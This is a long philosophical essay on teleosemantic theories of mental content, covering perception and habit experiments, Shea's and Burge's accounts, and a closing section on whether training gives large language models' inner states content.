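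Suppose a patient's sensitivity to a faint light, d′, is 1. If she has to choose which of two intervals contained the light, she should be right about 76 per cent of the time. But if the experimenter asks after each interval whether she saw anything, and she cautiously says yes only when the signal is very strong, she might say yes to 7 per cent of the lights and to fewer than 1 per cent of the blank intervals. Her caution would make her seem blind but remarkably good at guessing, even though all her answers came from the same weak signal.

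Given this calculation, a patient's denial isn't enough to settle whether the weak signal is conscious, though the calculation doesn't settle it either. Phillips's argument applies most easily to laboratory patients who say whether they saw a flash. It is harder to apply to TN, because he would have had to see enough to walk round a tripod while thinking that what he saw wasn't worth mentioning, or wasn't seeing at all. That is possible, since people move around dark rooms using glimpses they could hardly describe. If Phillips is right, TN may have been phenomenally conscious of the obstacles, and his failure to report them would partly reflect what he was willing to call seeing.

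### Effort and thirst

Stimuli that people don't notice might also change how much they want something. In experiments reported in 2005, Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger asked participants to say whether neutral faces were male or female. The participants were unaware that a happy or angry face had flashed up just before. Afterwards they poured themselves a fruit drink. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after hidden happy faces than after hidden angry ones, and in a second study they were willing to pay more for the drink. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change, so they didn't seem to be drinking more because they felt better.

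The study has the same weakness as other masking experiments, and the effect appeared only in participants who were already thirsty. If the effect is real, the extra drinking may be a by-product of a system whose states are about other people's moods. Selection or learning may well have favoured being readier to approach things when someone nearby is smiling, but it is much less plausible that either favoured drinking more because of a face on a screen. If the extra drinking is a by-product, a state with genuine content would help cause it, but that content wouldn't make the drinking appropriate.

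*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on animal sentience, describes related experiments. In one, former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they couldn't feel them. In another, people knew that squeezing a grip harder would win them more of the money at stake, and they squeezed harder after a hidden picture of a larger sum. The review points out that the experimenters had told people what to do in these tasks, so the results concern how hard people try, not what they learn. The people squeezing the grip intended to squeeze it and win money, but they didn't know why they squeezed harder on some trials than on others.

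A hidden cue may also have a less specific effect than a visible one. In *Subliminal determinants of cue-guided choice*, Garofalo, Sagliano and colleagues (2020) first paired pictures with rewards, then let people choose between responses that earned the same or similar rewards. Visible pictures pushed people towards the exact reward paired with them and towards rewards of a similar kind. Hidden pictures had only the more general effect. If a state's content depends on how the state is used, the hidden pictures seem to have produced states about something like "a good thing of this kind" rather than a particular reward.

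### Responding for a reward nobody wants

The experiments so far hide something from the person, whereas research on habits tests whether someone is acting to get the result of her action, whatever she is aware of. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill after eating that food so that they no longer wanted it. When the rats were next given the lever, pressing it delivered nothing, so they could not learn during the test that it led to something unpleasant. A rat that pressed less must have been using what it had learned about the result of pressing. If it pressed as much as before, psychologists would say that it pressed out of habit. Rats usually pressed less after moderate training, but Adams found that much longer training could make them keep pressing.

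This devaluation test makes Millikan's distinction between having a purpose and representing it partly testable. In both rats, pressing has the purpose of getting food, because food maintained it during training. But only the rat that stops pressing when it no longer wants the food gives us reason to think it represents food as the goal.

Habits have been harder to produce experimentally in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five experiments had failed to reproduce the effect of long training in humans. People who had practised more were no more likely to keep responding for a reward that had lost its value. These failures don't show that people lack habits, because half an hour in a laboratory may be too short to form one, and people who have just heard that a reward is worthless can easily remember it.

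A newer version of the test puts people under time pressure. In the experiment by Höhmann and colleagues, people learned over 400 trials to take or pass up four symbols, each of which led to one of two brands of ice cream. They had 600 milliseconds to respond. The experimenters then changed which brand earned points, so that for two of the symbols the old response was now wrong, and they tested people with the symbols in plain view and with the symbols masked. These were the results for the 75 people they analysed:

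| Symbol in the test | Correct response | Correct when visible | Correct when masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still worth taking | Take | 86% | 46% |
| Newly worth taking | Take | 54% | 44% |
| Still not worth taking | Pass | 86% | 56% |
| No longer worth taking | Pass | 67% | 56% |

People did much worse with visible symbols where their old response was now wrong. The old training made no difference when the symbols were masked, and people were just more likely to pass, whichever symbol was on the screen. So even a well-practised response seems to need a cue the person can see, though Höhmann and colleagues acknowledge that the masks may have been too strong. They also stress that the habit could still operate without awareness once someone has seen the cue.

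The experiment doesn't overturn the results of de Wit and colleagues, because it didn't compare people who had trained for different lengths of time. The instructions also told people to "put their habit in action", which may have encouraged them to repeat the old responses. But the experiment does distinguish acting without intention from acting without awareness. The people who took the wrong ice cream could see the symbol and had just heard which brand was worth having, so they were aware of everything important. They did something they didn't intend because practice had linked the symbol to the response.

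Whether such a slip counts as misrepresentation depends on the theory of content. On Dretske's account, the state that makes someone reach for the ice cream correctly represents the symbol. The response persists even though it is no longer useful, and nothing in the person need at that moment represent its old purpose of earning points. A follower of Millikan could say that the state also represents the ice cream as worth taking, just as a hen's call represents food as being present. The state would then be false, and the slip would count as misrepresentation.

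## When attributing content explains anything, 2010 to 2022

Practice seems enough to explain why people reached for the wrong ice cream, whether or not a state in them was false. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge raised a similar doubt about teleosemantics in general. He thinks we should say a system represents something only if saying so helps explain its behaviour in a distinctively psychological way. If a history of selection is enough for content, bacteria and plants have states with content. But biologists can already explain what these organisms do by describing what they respond to and how the response helps them survive.

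### Sensing and representing

Burge distinguishes sensing from representing. According to Vicente's *Burge on representation and biological function*, Burge thinks a merely sensory state only reacts to stimulation at the body's surface, while a perceptual state results from computing the likely cause of that stimulation in the surroundings. A system that does this has perceptual constancies, so a shirt still looks blue when the light gets dimmer. Burge holds that only perceptual states can be accurate or inaccurate, and that teleosemantics blurs the distinction because both kinds of state can have the function of carrying information. On his view, Dretske's magnetic bacteria would presumably only sense. Vicente replies that even if the distinction is real, it doesn't show that representing isn't a biological function, since perceptual states could have functions too.

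Burge also argues that selection doesn't favour accuracy as such. An animal that flees at every noise may be wrong about danger most of the time, but fleeing keeps it alive. The state that causes its flight therefore has the function of making it flee, whether or not the state is accurate. A chameleon's skin is different, because matching the background is what hides the animal.

Vicente accepts that a state can be inaccurate and still have useful effects. He answers that when selection recruits a state in the way Dretske describes, the state acquires two functions, indicating and causing, and can fail at one while performing the other. But the animal may have been wrong about danger from the start, so its state may never have reliably indicated danger. This is less of a problem for Millikan, who needs only enough correct alarms to explain why the response survived, as with the beavers' splashes.

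### Liberal and restrictive replies

One reply to Burge is to accept that simple organisms have representations. Artiga, in *Liberal Representationalism*, defends the view that representations are far more common than most philosophers allow and include the activity of cells in the retina. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Burge's case against the explanatory value of such representations assumes what it is meant to prove.

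Peter Schulte, one of the critics Artiga answers, responded in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* (2019). Artiga had attacked an argument from exclusion, roughly that once biology has explained what a bacterium does, content has nothing left to explain. Schulte thinks Artiga hasn't met the real challenge, which is a different one. The exclusion argument does seem too strong, since by the same reasoning a complete physical account of a human brain would leave nothing for beliefs to explain. But a liberal should still be able to say what we would fail to understand about a plant if we described its responses without mentioning content.

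Other teleosemanticists restrict the theory instead. In 2015 Schulte proposed that only systems with constancy mechanisms can produce sensory representations, and that all other representations depend on there being sensory ones. This theory isn't too liberal by Burge's own standard. In 2020 Patrick Butlin proposed that the consumer must be "active", meaning that one process generates the behaviour and a different one fits it to the surroundings. The fielder probably meets this condition, because her decision to go for the ball sets her running and the angle of her gaze only adjusts how she runs. A blink probably doesn't, because a single signal from the looming object controls the whole response.

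### Shea's three conditions

Both restrictions add a requirement to an existing theory. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) instead builds his theory around what representations explain. He argues that three features tend to occur together in animals, and that a system with all three has states with content.

The first is that the system produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A squirrel that falls on its way to a bird feeder can set out again from the ground. The inputs must differ in a way that matters to the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, which fails the test. If it also closes them when the light changes, it barely passes. A ball that shakes constantly will reach the bottom of a shallow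 crater from almost anywhere, but it fails because it isn't responding to anything.

The second feature is that the outcome's past effects have stabilised it. In earlier theories this happens through natural selection or learning, and Shea adds that it can also happen when the outcome helps the organism itself survive. When an *E. coli* bacterium detects a rising concentration of certain harmful chemicals, it tumbles and swims in a random new direction. This has kept the bacterium alive, which is partly why it is still there to tumble. Only the survival of organisms counts, because otherwise a leaking gas hose would have the function of leaking if the gas poisoned everyone who came to mend it.

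Unlike Nanay, who bases functions on what would be useful, Shea bases them on what has actually happened, partly because a future benefit can't explain why something happens now. He also lets a designer's intention replace stabilisation, though not in explaining where content first comes from.

The third feature is a set of inner components that the system uses to reach the outcome. Each has a relation to the world that the system can exploit, either a correlation or a structural correspondence, in which relations among inner states mirror relations among things outside, as on a map. A component represents whatever it stands in this relation to, provided that the relation explains how the system reaches the outcome. Whether the components represent the world correctly then explains why the system succeeds or fails.

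### A device that finds its charger

Shea illustrates the theory with a device that moves along a line. In this version, which uses invented numbers, a charger is at the 10-metre mark. One register, r, goes up by 1 for every metre between the device and the start of the line, and another, t, is set to 10. The device calculates δ = t − r and drives its wheels at δ ÷ 2 metres per second, going backwards if δ is negative.

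| Situation | Position | r | δ | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly, short of the charger | 4 m | 4 | 6 | 3 m/s forwards |
| Working properly, past the charger | 14 m | 14 | −4 | 2 m/s backwards |
| Working properly, at the charger | 10 m | 10 | 0 | Stopped |
| Noise adds 3 to r | 4 m | 7 | 3 | 1.5 m/s forwards |
| Noise adds 3 to r | 7 m | 10 | 0 | Stopped, 3 m short |

The device reaches the charger from different starting points and continues towards it even if someone blocks or pushes the device, so the outcome is modestly robust. Learning can stabilise the outcome. Suppose t changes at random from time to time until the device happens to stop at the charger, and recharging then fixes t at its current value. The device then keeps going back because it reached the charger once before. It gets there because r correlates with its position and δ with the distance left to go,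 so r and δ represent those quantities.

When noise adds 3 to r, the device stops at 7 metres because r represents it as being at 10. The value of δ is also wrong, although the subtraction is correct.

If the device had never recharged, stopping at 7 metres would not have been a failure. Shea makes this point with two monkeys that come into existence by accident. One reaches for grapes, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither monkey's reaching counts as a success or a failure. Once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, its reaching has helped it survive and has been reinforced by learning, so from then on it can succeed or fail. By the same reasoning, some of Swampman's states would acquire content soon after he came into existence.

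### Doing without a consumer or awareness

On Millikan's theory, we would have to say which part of the device consumes r. The subtraction uses r, but it also produces δ, which another part uses. Shea doesn't need to divide the device this way, because the functions that matter in his theory are outcomes that the whole system produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a possible advantage, since a highly interconnected system may not separate cleanly into producers and consumers.

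The theory also doesn't require awareness. Shea sets aside conscious states, beliefs and desires, and concentrates on processes such as those that guide a hand to a target. If experimenters move the target while a person's eyes are jumping from one point to another, her hand changes course and still reaches it, even if she doesn't notice the move. Goggles that shift everything she sees by 15 degrees make her miss by nearly that much at first, but over many trials she learns to reach the target again. When she takes them off, she misses in the other direction. Reaching the target is therefore a robust outcome that learning has stabilised.

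Neuroscientists explain such movements partly by a comparison between where the limb is and where it should go, much like the subtraction in the device. The person doesn't intend the first misses with the goggles, and Shea's theory would explain them by an inner state that misrepresents the positions of the hand and the target.

### What content adds to the mechanics

An engineer could predict every movement of the device from its registers and wheels without saying that any of them represented anything, so a critic might say that calling r the device's position is merely convenient for us. In "Content is pragmatic", a 2020 comment on Shea's book, Frances Egan criticised his claims about how useful representational explanations are. *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, a review of the book, refers readers to her comment on whether such explanations need genuine content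 at all.

Shea replied to some of his critics in 2020 and 2022, but the book already suggests an answer. The device turns its wheels differently from each starting point, and a description of the wheels alone would leave out that all these movements take it to the charger. Similarly, an animal's reactions to light and to sound may look unrelated until we realise that it uses both to track how far away something is. According to Shea, the inner components and their relations to the world explain how a system reaches an outcome, while its history explains why it does so.

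A critic could accept all this and say that the correlations and the history, rather than content, explain the behaviour, as Ludwig said about Dretske's rat. But for Shea, having content consists in having a correlation or correspondence that plays this part, so he doesn't need content to be a further cause. He justifies giving the combination its own name by arguing that the three features often occur together in nature, and that finding them in a system lets us infer a good deal more about it. This seems a good reason in the case of reaching, where psychologists have used such explanations to discover how people correct their movements.

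Shea's theory is less convincing in the cases that worried Burge, because it still seems to give content to many plants and bacteria. Shea accepts that content explains less in marginal cases, and says that if all cases were marginal, content would probably not be an important category. Michael Rescorla and John Krakauer think his requirements are too weak, and Todd Ganson thinks the line he draws doesn't matter much for explanation. The example of the two plants supports Ganson's view, because it is hard to believe that a plant has content if it closes in response to both light and temperature, but has none if it responds to temperature alone.

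### Behaviour that neither succeeds nor fails

Rupert (2021), in a comment with the same main title as the book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that cognitive scientists aren't generally trying to explain success. They try to explain why people's behaviour differs from what one would expect if nothing interesting were going on. For example, people asked to list furniture are more likely to write "lamp" if they have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it. Psychologists explain this by appealing to representations, but writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. The same goes for delusions, for throwing a broken can-opener across the room, and for refusing to eat fudge because it is shaped like faeces.

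Defining success by the person's own goals presupposes content, because goals already have content. Rupert points out that biological goals such as finding food do not obviously explain why people doodle on notebooks or refuse to eat. Learning helps with some of these cases because it can stabilise outcomes that do not benefit the organism. In one of Shea's examples, a rat learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain.

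Another possible answer is that a state gets its content from past successes and keeps it when it later causes something else. Rupert anticipates this answer and objects that, on Shea's theory, two states count as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way, and the processing behind a delusion may be quite different. This is a serious problem for delusions, but less so for slips like taking the wrong ice cream, where the state presumably works as it did in training. Rupert does allow that the process that stabilises behaviour could fix content in roughly the way Shea describes, even if psychologists aren't trying to explain success.

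He also objects to leaving out what people say about their own beliefs and actions, which is behaviour cognitive scientists also want to explain. Shea's theory may cover the state that sets the fielder's speed, but Shea doesn't offer it as an account of the belief she expresses when she says she watches the top of the ball's flight.

### Hutto and Myin on responding without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argued in books from 2013 and 2017 that selection can explain how an organism responds to things but not how it represents them. They accept that an organism's states can be directed at things and can fail to perform their function, but they think content depends on social practices. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) identify two requirements for content in this objection. A state with content must be something that can be true or false, and it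 must represent its object in a particular way, as Searle also requires.

Mann and Pain think that Millikan's theory meets the first demand. Hutto and Myin assume that teleosemantics gets content by adding a function to a natural correlation, such as the one between smoke and fire. That may be true of Dretske's and Neander's theories. But on Millikan's, what a signal is supposed to match depends on its consumer, so the signal that makes a frog snap at a shadow is false.

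In a harder example from John Haugeland, a species of bird has evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies where it lives are yellow. Every bird also avoids butterflies with a pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argued in 1998 that biology gives us no sense in which the whole species is mistaken, because this is how its members normally work. Mann and Pain reply that the stricter standards he wants might depend on functions that come from learning or culture. Millikan's theory also seems to allow a more direct answer. Avoiding butterflies helped the birds' ancestors only when the butterflies were poisonous, so the state that the stripes trigger can falsely represent poison in every member of the species.

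The second demand is easiest to see in human beliefs. A man who doesn't know that Mark Twain is his neighbour Sam Clemens reads that Twain has died and hardly cares, then hears that Clemens has died and is upset. If both beliefs have the same content, that content can't explain why he reacts differently. Mann and Pain answer that the explanation needn't come from content. On Millikan's account, he has two separate mental structures for the same man, each linked to a different name and different memories, and only the second belief uses the one linked to his memories of his neighbour.

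Mann and Pain suspect that without this second demand the dispute would be merely verbal, because both sides agree about how the frog's eyes and tongue work together. Hutto and Myin can call the frog's snap at a shadow a failed response and explain it by the same history that Millikan uses to call the signal false.

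## Whether training gives the states of AI systems content, 2018 to 2026

Hutto and Myin think that only creatures that take part in social practices such as language have states with content. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is a neural network trained to continue text. It produces language but did not evolve by natural selection, so on a teleosemantic theory any content its inner states have must come from training. This is possible in principle, since Papineau, Dretske and Shea all hold that learning can give states content, as natural selection can. Philosophers disagree about whether training is the right kind of history, and those who think it is disagree about whether it makes the states represent the world, the text, or what people believe.

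### What gradient descent keeps

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The modellers who evolved the catching network built many variants and kept the best. Large networks mostly learn by gradient descent instead, which adjusts a single network. This procedure measures how wrong the network's outputs are, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and moves every weight a little in the better direction.

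Dretske's rat can serve as an example. Suppose a network has one unit that is active when the light is on and another that is active when the fan is on. As before, each is on half the time, independently of the other. The network multiplies each unit's activity (1 or 0) by its weight and adds the results. The correct output is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. Each step changes a weight as follows, averaging over the four combinations of light and fan (0.4 is an invented step size):

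new weight = old weight + 0.4 × average of [(correct output − actual output) × activity of the unit]

| Steps of training | Weight from the light unit | Weight from the fan unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The fan's weight rises at first because the output is too low whenever the light is on, and the fan is running in half of those cases. But a positive weight makes the output too high when the fan runs alone. As the light's weight grows, this error matters more, and the procedure returns the fan's weight to zero.

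No networks competed in this example. At each step, the procedure calculated which way to adjust the network without trying out the alternatives, and one setting replaced another. It therefore did not select among variants as natural selection does. Dalla Riva (2026) makes the same distinction in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. He compares a single training run to the development of an organism, and says that selection acts on whole trained models, which developers copy, modify or abandon.

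Gradient descent looks more like learning in one individual. The light unit ends up controlling the output because its activity coincided with the light during training, and Dretske would count this past correlation as a structuring cause. His account requires only that the connection exists because of the correlation, so it applies even though engineers run gradient descent from outside and then stop, whereas an animal learns by living its life.

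### Reinforcement learning and goals

In supervised learning, each training example supplies the correct output for an input. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its outputs can affect which inputs it receives next. Patrick Butlin argued in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that reinforcement learning systems can have goals but supervised learning systems can't. Both learn to respond selectively to their inputs, so both meet Dretske's criteria for agency. But supervised learning only improves the response to each input separately, while reinforcement learning is sensitive to what a response leads to.

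A program that learns to label photographs doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A program that learns to play a video game may come to pick up a key that earns no points, because the key opens a door to something that does. Opening the door is then part of what picking up the key is for. If Butlin is right, supervised learning might produce states that describe things, as the light unit would on Dretske's theory, but it couldn't produce anything like a desire in Papineau's sense, which has the function of bringing something about.

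Language models usually go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next token (often a word or part of a word) in existing texts, where their predictions do not affect what comes next. Later, developers reward whole answers, in which each token affects what follows. On Butlin's argument, any goals would have to come from this later stage.

### The case that language models refer to the world

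In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether a system that knew no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry would lead only to other entries, never to the things the words stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same difficulty for language models, which turn words into vectors (long lists of numbers). They argue that a model's states can be about things in the world, but they do not claim that the model understands anything.

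They find that theories of content widely agree on two conditions. A state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. The state must also have gained the function of carrying this information through selection or learning, because otherwise it could never misrepresent.

A model trained only on text has had no contact with most of what the text describes, but people wrote the text, and people do have such contact. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because we learned of it through a chain of other people. They think a language model is one more link in such a chain.

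They also argue that neither a body nor sensory data is necessary or sufficient for reference to the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect words with sights and movements in great detail, but like a language model, it would only be predicting the next item in data that other beings had gathered.

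### What the evidence from inside models supports

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have found some of the information that the first condition requires. In probing, one of their methods, they train a small additional program to read a fact from a network's activity. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite 2021 work by Liétard and colleagues, whose probes did better than chance at predicting the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 examples of colour words paired with the numerical codes computers use for them, and it then produced good codes for other colour words.

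The best-known case from that period is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its activity, although its training data never included a board. This suggested that learning to predict a sequence can lead a network to track whatever the sequence depends on. But Othello is a small domain with exact rules, and every move in the data depends on the state of the board.

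More recent work studies ordinary language models. Dalla Riva cites a 2025 finding by Gurnee and colleagues that a model tracks how many characters a line of text contains so far and uses the count to predict where the line will break. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it connects the state with something the model does, although line length is only a fact about the text.

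Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow, their inner states become more alike in structure because they all approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between models doesn't determine what any of them represents. Two models that match perfectly could both mistake a horse in poor light for a dog, so the disjunction problem arises for two models just as it does for one. Landau and Keren also report that when Gröger and colleagues allowed for chance correlations in large networks, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, although the models still matched in which items they placed close to one another.

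A match in structure between a model's states and the world isn't enough to give those states content, because such matches are too easy to find. Iwan Williams argued in 2025 that such a match could be enough if the model exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task, which is close to Shea's view. The difficulty Williams sees is that a system confined to text seems to have only textual tasks to succeed at.

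### Next-word training

Whether next-word training meets the second condition depends on what function it gives a model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that this training alone gives a model a function that concerns only language. The model succeeds if it predicts the right word, whether or not the text is true. According to Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023), which criticises the newer version of their paper, they later added an argument that predicting words also selects for states that track regularities in the world. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from 2026.) *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, concludes instead that before any further training, a model's features represent statistics about which words occur together.

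The dispute resembles the one about the frog. Suppose a model has a state that leads it to expect "south" in stories about people travelling from Paris to Lyon. The state might represent that Lyon is south of Paris, or only that certain words tend to go together. The geography of France explains why writers used those words. But while Millikan could appeal to what the consumer of the frog's state needed, which was food, success in next-word training did not require Lyon to be in the south. The prediction would have been just as successful if every writer had been mistaken, and a model can learn the geography of an invented country from novels in the same way.

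So the conference paper seems to have the stronger argument about this stage, at least for theories like Millikan's. The word "co-occurrence" may suggest something too simple, since a model could register quite elaborate structure in its texts. But the structure of the texts would still be what explained the model's success.

### Preference training

Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second model learns to predict these rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

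Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training that rewards answers for matching the facts supplies what next-word training lacks. It makes producing true answers one of the model's functions, so a false answer is a failure to perform that function. The model can have this function without performing it reliably, just as a beaver's tail splash can have the function of signalling danger even if most splashes are false alarms.

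*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts that fine-tuning changes what a model represents, but holds that it redirects the model towards human beliefs. A simple example shows why one might think so. Suppose people judge 1,000 answers and reward exactly those they believe:

| | Judges believe it | Judges don't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 900 | 40 |
| False answers | 50 | 10 |

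The rewards match the judges' beliefs in all 1,000 cases and the truth in 910. A follower of Millikan could reply that the truth explains most of the judges' beliefs, and so most of the rewards. But the 50 false answers also earned rewards, which strengthened whatever had produced those answers. Pellets never fed a frog, so they could not have strengthened its snapping in this way. On these figures, the training history favours a state that tracks what people will believe.

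That result depends on where the reward comes from. Developers also train models on problems that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The reward then doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the program works. This training is more likely to give a model's states content about something other than human opinion, although that content may be only about the tests.

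The conference paper argues that, at least in the case of understanding, a system could have competence relevant to the world without having states directed at the world. It doesn't conclude that models are incompetent.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that functions can also come from a prompt, without any change to the model's weights. If a user includes a few solved examples, the model will often solve similar problems. The examples set a standard of success for as long as the conversation lasts. Dalla Riva's work implies that if a model with fixed weights responds identically to two situations under every possible prompt, no examples will make it tell them apart. A prompt can therefore create new uses only for distinctions the model can already make.

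### A borrowed connection to the world

Cojocariu thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In his view, teleosemantics became credible through cases like the frog, whose ancestors went hungry when their detectors failed. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, he argues, and any connection they have with the world comes from the people who judge their answers. A child learning the word "cat" attaches it to a pattern left by her earlier encounters with cats, whereas a language model has only the public pattern of how people use the word.

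This objection combines two facts about language models, that their rewards depend on human judgement and that a model trained on text has no direct access to what it is supposed to represent. Only the second distinguishes them from many trained animals. Someone who trains a guide dog to stop at kerbs rewards it when she sees a kerb, but the dog can see the kerb for itself, and we don't conclude that its inner state is about her beliefs.

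It also weakens the comparison with uranium. Someone who has only read about uranium can connect what she reads with her experiences of handling metals and being ill. A text-only model has no similar experiences. Still, Cojocariu's question differs somewhat from Coelho Mollo and Millière's. He holds that even a cat tracking a mouse has no representations with truth conditions, though its mind is firmly connected to the mouse. A model could lack that kind of connection and still have content in the sense that teleosemantics tries to explain.

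### Which distinctions training preserves

In a study from April 2026, Dalla Riva examines which situations a model must distinguish to predict text as well as possible. He proves that a model can treat situations as the same without predicting any worse if the next words have the same probabilities after each of them in the training texts. If the probabilities differ, treating the situations as the same raises the model's average error above the lowest achievable, by an amount that depends on how much the probabilities differ.

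Suppose it has either rained or not, with equal probability, and a text begins "The streets were". If it rained, the next word is "wet" 90 per cent of the time and "dry" otherwise. If it didn't, the percentages are reversed. A model that distinguishes the two situations has an average loss of 0.469 bits on this word, while a model that merges them can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. Merging therefore adds 0.531 bits to the loss. If only one context in 100 depends on the rain in this way, and the rest don't depend on it at all, merging raises the average loss by about 0.005 bits.

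Dalla Riva also considers a model under pressure to be simple. If each bit of complexity carries an invented penalty of 0.01, distinguishing two equally likely situations incurs a penalty of 0.01. That is more than the 0.005 gained by distinguishing them, so the best policy is to ignore the rain. Training that made the rain matter more often would reverse this.

The proof concerns the best possible predictor, not the network that gradient descent finds. Dalla Riva also uses "representation" for any difference that shows up in a model's predictions, which is a much weaker condition than having content. But his result is useful to a teleosemanticist, who needs to know what information was useful to preserve during training.

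He tested the theory on a very small language model. The situations it had to tell apart were different languages, and the texts were translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. Models trained on English, French and German did worse on Italian and Finnish, and worse still on the undeciphered Voynich manuscript. Separately trained models also disagreed more with one another the further the text was from their training data.

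Further experiments added selection among models. Lisp programs contain many nested brackets, which must balance. Dalla Riva varied how much of the training code kept its brackets, and removed them from the rest. He never labelled which code was balanced. He measured how much more predictable real code was to the models than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002, or practically nothing, when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did.

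He then let a population of training recipes evolve for 25 generations, with recipes that produced better scores more likely to have descendants. The average proportion of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. In a similar experiment, the recipes differed in how much of the later training used code labelled as balanced or unbalanced. The average amount rose from 0.46 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the labels directly helped the models with the test.

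The experiment involves two histories, which give functions to different things. Each model became sensitive to brackets because this helped it predict code. The bracket-rich recipes spread because they produced models with that sensitivity. Similarly, evolution favoured a way of learning about food in Garcia's rats, and a particular rat then learned to avoid soap.

The languages and the brackets are both features of text, so neither can show whether a model represents anything beyond text. Dalla Riva also says his assumptions about selection fit small laboratory populations better than commercial models. Commercial models' tasks can change quickly, and engineers may change their own goals.

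### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, argues that the purposes for which people make and use AI systems are a better basis for the systems' content than training is. A system has what the abstract calls a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for a task. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted of predicting words. A component gets its function from how it helps the system perform its task.

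Engineers don't design the components of a trained network one by one, and usually don't know what each one does. According to the abstract, Hurshman argued in 2024 that such components therefore have no functions derived from anyone's intentions. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known this, but according to the abstract, forming those structures was still the minerals' function, because that is how the concrete did what the builders wanted.

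The example doesn't clearly favour deployment functions over selected effects. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because their earlier harbours had lasted, the minerals also have a selected-effect function, and the two accounts would disagree only about the first batch.

They do differ in the case of an invented chatbot component, K. K becomes active when the chatbot is considering a claim that people often repeat, and makes the chatbot more likely to assert it. Next-word training kept K because such claims are likely to turn up again. Most of them are true, so K also helps the chatbot answer factual questions. Then a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It isn't, but people often say it is, so K becomes active and the chatbot says yes.

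| | Function from training | Deployment function |
|---|---|---|
| What K is supposed to track | Whether people often repeat the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Is K wrong about the Great Wall? | No | Yes |
| Why the chatbot answers falsely | It relies on a correct signal of popularity as if it were a signal of truth | K misrepresents the claim as true |

According to the abstract, deployment functions suit interpretability research better, because researchers mostly want to explain how a model performs its present tasks and to fix its faults. Deployment functions explain why K's response to the question about the Great Wall is a fault. But to predict that the chatbot will also repeat other popular myths, we need to know that K responds to popularity. Defenders of the abstract could fairly reply that researchers can discover this by testing K as it is now. K's history also explains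 why the chatbot contains such a component, and gives us reason to think that more text repeating the myths may strengthen it.

Deployment functions also make content depend on the customer. If another company uses the same chatbot to find out what people commonly say, K's response to the question about the Great Wall is correct. Even in the first company's chatbot, one could say that K helps by tracking popularity, which usually goes with truth, rather than truth itself. It isn't clear which of these descriptions the abstract's definition supports, so the same problem arises as with the frog.

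Deployment functions can't explain content in general, because they depend on people's intentions, which already have content. The abstract proposes them only for AI systems, which avoids the circularity as long as something else explains what people's intentions are about. Millikan could treat a deployment function like the function a screwdriver gets from its user, and say that K has one function from training and another from use.

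### Copies and accidents

Developers can copy a trained network exactly. No one has trained the copy, but its weights have their values because training gave those values to the original. On a selected-effect account, the copy's states should therefore have the same functions and contents as the original's, just as a new heart has the same function as earlier hearts.

A network that acquired the same weights as a trained one by chance would resemble Swampman, so on a historical theory its states would at first be about nothing. Landau and Keren suggest that Shea's theory makes such cases less of an obstacle for AI, since a system can acquire content after it starts learning from feedback. This might not help an accidental language model much, because a model's weights usually stay fixed during use. It would need further training, or perhaps a period in which people kept and copied it because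 its answers were good. On the deployment account, its states would have content as soon as someone used it to answer questions.

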